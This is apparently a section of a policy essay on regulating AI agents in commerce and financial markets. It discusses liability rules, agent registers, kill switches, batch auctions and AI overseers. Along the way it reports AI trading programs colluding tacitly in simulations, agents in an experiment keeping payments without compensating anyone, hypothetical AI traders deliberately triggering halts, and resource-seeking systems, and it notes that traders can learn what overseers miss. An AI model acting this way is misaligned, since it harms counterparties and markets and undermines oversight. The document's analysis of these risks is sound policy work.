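The Innovation Attorney writes in *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company* that, under the bill, an agent's contract binds the AIC only if the AIC's compliance system can prove that the agent acted within its authority. The June draft contains no such condition, and Quinn's November article still linked to that draft. The description may reflect Norm Ai's product, in which a second AI checks each action against the company's limits and records the result.

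Making proof of an agent's authority a condition of a contract would be a mistake. A supplier might deliver $80,000 of goods and then learn that the buyer's software had not recorded the agent's authority. Because the buyer controls the software, it would have the only evidence and a reason not to find it. As The Innovation Attorney recognises, ordinary law would probably bind the AIC if the supplier could not have known about the internal limit. Compliance records are more useful as evidence in a dispute than as a test of whether a contract exists.

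The Innovation Attorney also asks whether courts in other states would respect the shield when an AIC harms one of their residents. The draft sends disputes over an AIC's transactions to Delaware's Court of Chancery and treats counterparties who receive the required disclosures as having agreed to this. But an injured bystander in Ohio would not have agreed, and could ask an Ohio court to apply Ohio law.

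### Registers and identities

Several proposals focus on identifying the person behind an agent. Werbach's *Agents, Inc* proposes a register of AI agents modelled partly on company registration. Requirements would vary with the risk, and limited liability would give operators a reason to register. Courts could still make owners pay in cases of abuse, a remedy known as piercing the corporate veil.

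A register would let a supplier look up who answers for the agent that has just placed an order, but it would not explain why the agent placed it. The operator would bear any remaining loss unless registration also limited its liability, in which case some of that loss would fall on the people the agent deals with.

Identity is harder to define for software than for people, since one model may run as thousands of copies and may soon change. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, 2026) proposes "A-corps", companies that humans own and AI systems run. Naming the owner ties an AI system's actions to a human, which solves what the article calls the thin identity problem. The thick identity problem is finding a lasting entity with coherent goals, so that penalties can influence it.

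The A-corp is supposed to solve the thick problem through incentives. It would own the computing power and other resources that AI systems need for their goals. The systems in control would therefore share control only with others that had the same goals, and each company would come to behave like one consistent actor. It would respond to liability because a fine would leave it with fewer resources. Nobody would need to know its decision rule, just as regulators can fine an oil company without knowing what its directors are thinking.

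This argument depends on AI systems that pursue lasting goals and value resources, and in 2025 there was limited evidence that such systems existed. If they exist, A-corps could add to the danger Christiano described from influence-seeking systems, because A-corps would reward systems for acquiring resources and keeping outsiders from sharing control. The human owner would still lose whatever the company owned, and creditors would bear the remaining losses if the owner had limited liability.

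### Arbitration and agents that refuse

Operators could also settle more of these questions by contract. The American Arbitration Association, which administers private dispute resolution, has a Legal Context Protocol that takes this approach. Before their agents trade, two operators can agree on whose law applies, which logs count as evidence and who will decide a dispute. An arbitrator can then work from the record without having to explain how either model works. The operators can divide the remaining loss however they like, for example by capping each side's liability at $100,000.

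Arbitration is quick and works across borders, but it binds only those who agreed to it, so it cannot help a bystander. An agent may also accept a one-sided arbitration clause as readily as any other term. Arbitrators' decisions are usually confidential, so if the same faulty agent harmed 300 suppliers, each might think its case was unusual.

Other proposals try to prevent the harm. *Law-Following AI* (2025), a law review article, argues that developers should build AI agents to refuse unlawful orders, even from the people they serve. The law could place duties on the agents themselves without giving them rights or treating them as people. Kulveit and colleagues worried that governments would lose officers who might refuse an order, and such agents could partly replace them.

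An agent has to notice that an order is unlawful before it can refuse, and the agents in Anthropic's office shop were poor at noticing legal problems. The law may also be unclear. Breach of contract is particularly awkward because some economists defend it when the party in breach pays full compensation, so a developer would have to decide whether an agent may break a contract on those terms. In the catering experiment, many agents kept the last payment without compensating anyone.

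Law-following design makes it less important to explain each decision, but someone still has to verify that the agent will refuse unlawful orders. Tests can show that it refused 1,000 of them but can't show that it will recognise the next one. The proposal also leaves open who pays when an agent fails. The operator could claim to have bought a law-following agent in good faith, and the developer could reply that the operator's instructions were misleading. A legislature that required such agents would still need a rule of attribution, and UETA's rule, that the operator pays, would be a sensible default for contracts.

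## Rules for markets and supervisors

Liability law decides who pays after an AI agent causes a loss, while market regulators try to limit losses in advance. They had regulated automated trading for years before language models arrived. Most of their rules restrict what a program can do to a market, regardless of how the program makes decisions, so they also cover AI agents fairly well. Proposals for further rules differ in how much regulators would need to understand about the systems.

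### Controls that already apply

In the US, a rule the SEC adopted after the Flash Crash requires brokers to block orders before they reach an exchange if they exceed preset credit or capital limits, or if their price or size suggests a mistake. EU rules in force since January 2018 require trading firms to cap the price, value and volume of their orders and the number of messages they send. Nobody needs to understand the trading algorithm to apply these limits, because software only compares a number with a limit. But each limit applies to only one quantity, so a cap on the size of single orders would probably not have stopped the selling program in the Flash Crash, which sold in small pieces.

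EU firms must also test an algorithm away from the live market before they use it, and check each year that their systems can handle twice the busiest message traffic of the previous six months. US rules leave more of the testing to brokers and exchanges. Testers can check traffic capacity without understanding the algorithm, but to test for bad behaviour they need some idea of what to look for. Even then, a learned rule that passes may still fail in a situation nobody tried.

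A kill switch lets a firm cancel all its outstanding orders at once. The EU requires one, and US exchanges offer them to brokers. Staff can use it without knowing what has gone wrong, but they have to notice the problem first, so EU firms must have monitoring that raises an alert within five seconds. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute. At that rate, a five-second delay would have cost it about $830,000, and the losses would have continued until someone acted.

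Circuit breakers halt trading after a large price move. In the US, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 stops share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 7% rule halted the market four times in March 2020. Separate limits pause trading in individual shares. On August 24, 2015, they caused nearly 1,300 pauses, which made it harder to price funds that held many of those shares. EU exchanges must also be able to halt trading, but they set their own thresholds. Halts are automatic, but their main purpose is to give people time to work out what has happened, which is harder if they cannot read the programs involved.

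A few rules assume that someone understands the algorithm. Compliance staff at EU firms must have at least a general understanding of how their firm's trading algorithms work. Since 2017, people who design trading algorithms at US brokers have had to register and pass an exam. A firm that trades with a language model could probably meet both requirements by describing the model's inputs, instructions and limits, even if it couldn't explain a single trade. In 2015 the CFTC proposed giving itself access to trading firms' source code, though the code would have revealed little about what a model had learned. It dropped the plan in 2020 and adopted general principles for exchanges instead.

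None of these controls would catch the collusion seen in simulations, because the trading programs raised their profits by placing smaller orders, which would stay within every limit.

### Regulators in late 2026

On October 28, the CFTC held the first in an announced series of public roundtables on new financial technologies (CFTC, 2026). One session covered highly advanced AI and the other agents that trade on someone's behalf. The agenda listed questions for discussion and included no regulatory decisions, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC to Examine Super Intelligence Trading Agents at Oct. 28 Forum* (2026).

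CFTC chairman Michael Selig gave the example of a refrigerator that earns rewards on a cryptocurrency and spends them on groceries. EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026) reports that he asked whether the developer of such an agent should register, who is responsible for what it does, and how regulators could identify the customer behind its trades. Existing rules assume that regulators can identify each participant and its role. Selig also warned that agents built on similar models might trade alike, but he expected agents to give small traders risk-management tools that only institutions have had.

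CFTC chair Selig promised a "grounded" approach to agentic finance that takes account of the risks, and asked the industry for suggestions, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*. WatersTechnology's *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair* reports that he has also indicated the agency may write new rules for AI in trading and financial advice. His questions concern identity and responsibility, which regulators can settle without explaining any agent's decisions.

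The CFTC may struggle to do much more. PwC's *CFTC's Selig on the Hill* (2026) reports that in April Selig was the only commissioner on a body designed for five, and that he told Congress the agency was using AI partly to make up for limited resources.

The UK Parliament's Treasury Committee urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in January to run AI-specific stress tests. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from the largest economies, found in October 2025 that many authorities were at an early stage in monitoring how financial firms use AI.

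### Why a kill switch may be an illusion

Brunnermeier accepts that circuit breakers have helped contain flash crashes, but he expects AI traders to learn to exploit them. Traders who think a halt is near may rush to sell before it starts and so trigger it, which economists call the magnet effect. An AI trader could also cause a halt on purpose to freeze out rivals, or position itself for the auction that reopens trading.

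China's experience suggests that the magnet effect doesn't require AI. In January 2016, the country introduced a 15-minute trading halt after a 5% fall and a closure for the day after a 7% fall. On January 7, the market reached both thresholds within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the system that evening. The thresholds were unusually close together, so the episode is better evidence against that design than against halts in general.

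Brunnermeier's objection is to kill switches that shut down AI trading as a whole. A single firm's kill switch is much less disruptive, because other firms can go on trading. Suppose a trading firm has bought $50 million of shares and is selling futures to protect against a fall. If a regulator shuts the firm down after it has sold $20 million of futures, the other $30 million of shares is unprotected, and a 5% fall costs the firm $1.5 million. Its lenders may then demand cash that it can raise only by selling assets. If this happens to hundreds of firms at once, while the programs that usually buy are also switched off, the shutdown could cause the crash it was meant to prevent.

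A regulator who expects this will hesitate to use the kill switch. Suppose, for illustration, that a malfunction would cost $50 billion if trading continued, and a shutdown would cost $80 billion. The regulator would let trading continue, and firms that knew this would have little reason to fear the switch. If people had somewhere else to trade, a shutdown might cost only $20 billion, and the threat would become credible. Brunnermeier sees this as one benefit of a separate market for people, but his main aim is to stop trouble in AI trading from spreading to everyone, so that people can go on trading.

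### Separate venues for slow and fast trading

He proposes one venue for slow, simple orders and another for fast trading dominated by AI. If the fast venue failed, the regulator could let essential business move to the slow one. People would also keep their trading skills by using the slow venue.

Splitting trading between a fast and a slow venue lowers liquidity in normal times, because buyers and sellers in different places find it harder to meet. The slow venue could also be overwhelmed when trading moves there. If it normally handled 5% of all trading and the rest moved to it, it would have to handle 20 times its usual volume. Even if only a quarter of the fast venue's business was essential and had to move, the volume would be almost six times the usual, and the slow venue's traders would never have handled so much. The regulator would have to rehearse the move, and perhaps pay dealers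 to stand ready.

It is also unclear how the slow venue would keep AI out. An exchange can enforce a speed limit or a ban on complicated orders without understanding any trader, but it can't tell whether a person who types in an order is following an AI system's advice. So a speed limit would protect the slow venue from a crash that unfolds in seconds, but not from thousands of people whose AI advisers all recommend selling on the same afternoon. Traders would also compare prices across the two venues, so a collapse in one would soon affect the other unless the regulator stopped trading in both.

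The US exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second, which reduces the advantage of the fastest traders without excluding them. A separate venue that would take over when AI trading fails has been proposed but not built.

### Batch auctions and random clearing times

Most stock exchanges handle orders one at a time during the day, so whoever arrives first gets the best available price. In a batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short period and then fills as many as it can at a single price. Suppose that in one second buyers bid for 100 shares at up to $10.02, 200 at up to $10.01 and 100 at up to $10.00. Sellers offer 100 shares at $10.00 or more, 200 at $10.01 or more and 100 at $10.03 or more.

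| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer | Shares that can trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| $10.01 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| $10.02 | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| $10.03 | 0 | 400 | 0 |

The exchange chooses $10.01, the price at which the most shares trade. The buyer who was willing to pay $10.02 also pays $10.01, and it doesn't matter who sent an order first within that second.

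Batch auctions make speed less valuable. Suppose 200 shares are on offer at $10.01 when news makes them worth $10.11 each. On an ordinary exchange, the fastest trader can buy them all and gain $20 at the slower seller's expense. In a batch auction, everyone who has seen the news bids for the same shares, so the price rises towards $10.11 and the seller gets most of the gain.

Fast traders might still wait until the last instant to see what others do. A random closing time discourages this. If the auction is equally likely to end at any moment between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds, a trader who waits 0.9 seconds misses it 40% of the time.

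Brunnermeier recommends these measures against collusion, together with less detailed public data, because they hide who cheated and delay the punishment. The delay probably matters little. In the earlier example of two traders, each earns 10 per round by holding back, 16 by cheating and 4 once both trade heavily. If cheating goes unpunished for *k* rounds, holding back earns at least as much as cheating when *δ*ᵏ ≥ 0.5. At *δ* = 0.9, the other trader has to react within six rounds to deter cheating. But if rounds last one second, *δ* is very close to 1, because traders hardly care whether they earn money now or a second later. At *δ* = 0.99999, the punishment could come about 69,000 rounds late and still deter cheating.

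Hiding information is more promising than batching orders. Dou and colleagues found collusion in a simulated market that already filled each round's orders together at one price, much like a batch auction. When they withheld the last price, the extra profit from collusion disappeared. But a real exchange that hid its prices would harm everyone who relies on them, and blurring prices might encourage the other kind of collusion, in which unlucky losses make programs too cautious.

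The finance professor Thierry Foucault and his colleagues let algorithms set prices for an asset and found that the algorithms usually didn't reach competitive prices. The researchers could easily describe this behavior but struggled to predict or explain it, Foucault said at a panel in May, published as the Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026). Regulators who can't predict how algorithms will respond to a new market design have to test it first.

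An exchange can run batch auctions without understanding the traders, and these auctions have the longest record of any of these proposals. Many exchanges open and close the day with an auction, and some end it at a random time. Cboe Europe runs auctions lasting up to a tenth of a second. Taiwan's stock exchange ran them every few seconds throughout the day until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. These examples show that batch auctions are practical, but none was a test of whether they prevent collusion between AI traders.

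### Liability for collusion without proof of intent

Competition law usually requires evidence of an agreement, and programs that learn to collude leave no such evidence. Brunnermeier suggests holding firms liable for the outcome and making them prove that they did not collude. A court would not have to read the programs. A firm that couldn't explain its own program would be in a weak position, so firms would have a reason to choose programs they could explain.

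The court would still need to know what profits would be under competition. In the main experiment by Dou and colleagues, collusion raised profits by about 10%, which the researchers knew because they could calculate the competitive level. Suppose a real firm's monthly profits typically vary by 50% around their average, independently from month to month. Even if the court knew the competitive average exactly, it would need 100 months of data before a 10% excess was twice the usual statistical error, and by then the firm would have replaced its programs several times.

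High profits can have causes other than collusion. In the Atlanta Fed's transcript, Foucault warns that the large fixed costs of AI may give early investors better information and more market power. A court could mistake that advantage for collusion. And if two programs trade cautiously only because each had bad luck in training, it is hard to say what their owners should have done differently.

Outcome liability for tacit collusion is so far only a proposal. The nearest precedent is the EU's law on market manipulation, which lets regulators penalise trades that send misleading signals without having to prove that the trader meant to mislead. That law is easier to apply than outcome liability would be, because investigators can examine particular orders instead of estimating how a whole market should have behaved. A safer first step would be to treat unusual profits as grounds for an investigation.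 The regulator could then rerun the programs with altered prices and check whether they punish price cuts.

### Requiring different designs

Brunnermeier also proposes that regulators require a variety of AI trading designs, so that fewer systems coordinate or make the same mistake together. One small experiment provides some support for this, as a Q-learning program and a language model failed to sustain collusion.

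Using several models makes it less likely that all traders fail together, but it makes partial failures more common. Suppose each model makes a serious selling error on 2% of days. If every trader uses the same model, they all sell together on those days. If three models have equal shares of the market and err independently, all three fail together on about one day in 125,000, but at least one fails on 5.9% of days. Using several models is therefore better only if the market can absorb a third of its traders selling at once.

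At the Atlanta panel, the investor and researcher Paul Kedrosky described a simulation in which adaptive AI traders with only about 6% of the market caused rapid convergence and a series of crises. In his account, they converged because they were all watching the whole market in real time. If that is the cause, traders with different designs could still move together when they react to the same data.

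Models from rival companies can also differ less than they appear to, because they learn from much of the same writing. Kedrosky's group tested language models on seven disguised financial episodes, from the Great Depression to the interest-rate scares since 2022. The models tended to be too calm about real crises and to overreact to trivial events, which Kedrosky attributes to the human writing they learned from.

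A regulator could address this by comparing what systems do in the same simulated crisis, without examining how they work. It would then need the power to object to a firm's model because too many others use it, even if the model itself is sound. Brunnermeier wants regulation to discourage product differentiation among AI suppliers so that customers can switch easily, but interchangeable models are likely to behave alike. Regulators might get both easy switching and varied behavior by requiring variety in the trading systems built on top of the models, but no regulator appears to have tried to impose either.

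### Supervisors with better models

Another proposal is that nobody should release an AI model or AI-based financial product to the public until the supervisor has a more capable one. A supervisor with the best model could simulate how traders would exploit a new rule or search for collusion across millions of orders.

The plan would delay useful products whenever the supervisor fell behind, and it would make a public agency depend on AI companies for early access to their best systems. Brunnermeier also ties the condition to public release, so a hedge fund that built a powerful model for its own use would not have to wait, even though that is the kind of trader the supervisor would most need to match.

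A more capable model wouldn't necessarily be able to explain a weaker one. It might predict the weaker model's behavior well, which would be useful, but people would still have to check its explanation of why the weaker model sold an asset. Law360 reported that the CFTC is building AI to police markets, but no supervisor is known to have a guaranteed lead over the firms it watches.

Brunnermeier also suggests that supervisors could vet firms' AI models, as they have done since the Basel II agreement of 2004 with the models some banks use to calculate how much capital they need. That precedent is discouraging, because regulators came to distrust the low figures some banks produced and agreed in 2017 that a bank's total could not fall below 72.5% of the result of the standard calculation. If supervisors needed a crude minimum for models that people had written and documented, they will probably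 need one for models that nobody can read. Brunnermeier prefers strict, simple rules in most cases, but admits that they penalise good and bad risks alike.

### A stress test for the loss of a model

Central banks already test whether banks could survive a recession. Brunnermeier would add a scenario in which a widely used AI model fails, is compromised or is suddenly withdrawn. Banks and exchanges would have to show that they could switch to a rival model or an earlier version and keep critical services running.

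A test of whether firms can switch AI suppliers has to include all the firms at once, because many banks may need their backup suppliers at the same time. If a supplier with 40% of the market fails and all its customers move, the remaining suppliers need to serve 67% more demand. A replacement system given the same instructions may also approve different loans or trades, so firms should run it on last month's cases and compare its decisions with the original system's.

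This test is the easiest of the proposals to justify because it costs little compared with splitting a market and nobody has to understand either model. Regulators could build on EU rules that have applied since January 2025, which require financial firms to plan how they would leave a technology supplier that supports an important function. The test would be less useful against a model that someone had secretly corrupted, because firms would have no sign that they should switch.

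Brunnermeier wants a second scenario to cover prices. Early in 2026, fears that AI agents would replace conventional business software cut the software sector's market value by about a fifth within weeks. A bank with a perfect backup model could still lose money on loans to software companies.

### Separate markets for agents

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) considers giving AI agents a separate place to trade, whereas Brunnermeier would give one to people. The paper classifies agent economies by whether someone designed them or they simply emerged, and by how "permeable" they are, meaning how easily events inside them affect the ordinary economy and the reverse. The researchers expect a large, permeable agent economy to emerge by accident unless people build something else.

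A separate currency can make the boundary less permeable. Two agents that want the same hotel room for their users could bid in agent credits, and the one that gave up the room could spend its compensation on a later request. Suppose agents hold credits worth $1 billion, and the exchange lets them convert at most $20 million a day into dollars. If the credits lose half their value, the owners are $500 million poorer, but panic selling can move only $20 million a day into other markets. The limit slows the spread of the crisis even if nobody knows what any agent is thinking. It fails if a bank has lent dollars against the credits, because the bank can lose money without any credits passing through the exchange.

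Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a completely sealed market would be useless, since agents have to buy things that people want. They add that no single participant controls how permeable the boundary is. Each firm may gain by connecting its agents directly to ordinary markets, even if all firms would be safer with a barrier. Researchers have built small agent markets for experiments, but an economy with its own currency and a managed boundary remains an idea.

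Agents can make thousands of decisions before a person reads one, so the proposal relies on limits set in advance and on AI overseers that work at machine speed. If the overseers are opaque too, they add speed and coverage but no explanation. They can still be useful, because people can measure their performance without understanding how they work. A regulator could plant 1,000 forbidden trades and count how many the overseer stops. The AI reviewer in Vaid's experiments caught nearly every cheat, though the rule it enforced was unusually clear.

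Adding a second overseer helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two overseers that each miss 10% of violations independently would together miss 1%, but two copies of the same model might still miss nearly 10%. Traders could also learn what the overseers overlook, so the regulator would have to keep testing them with new planted violations.

An overseer's powers should depend on how much harm it could do by mistake. If it reviews a million legitimate trades a day and wrongly blocks one in 1,000, it stops 1,000 trades a day. That is tolerable if it can only pause a trade until someone checks it, although a pause can be costly in a fast market and 1,000 checks are a lot of work. An opaque overseer that could sell a firm's holdings or shut down a market would need the same limits as the agents it watches.
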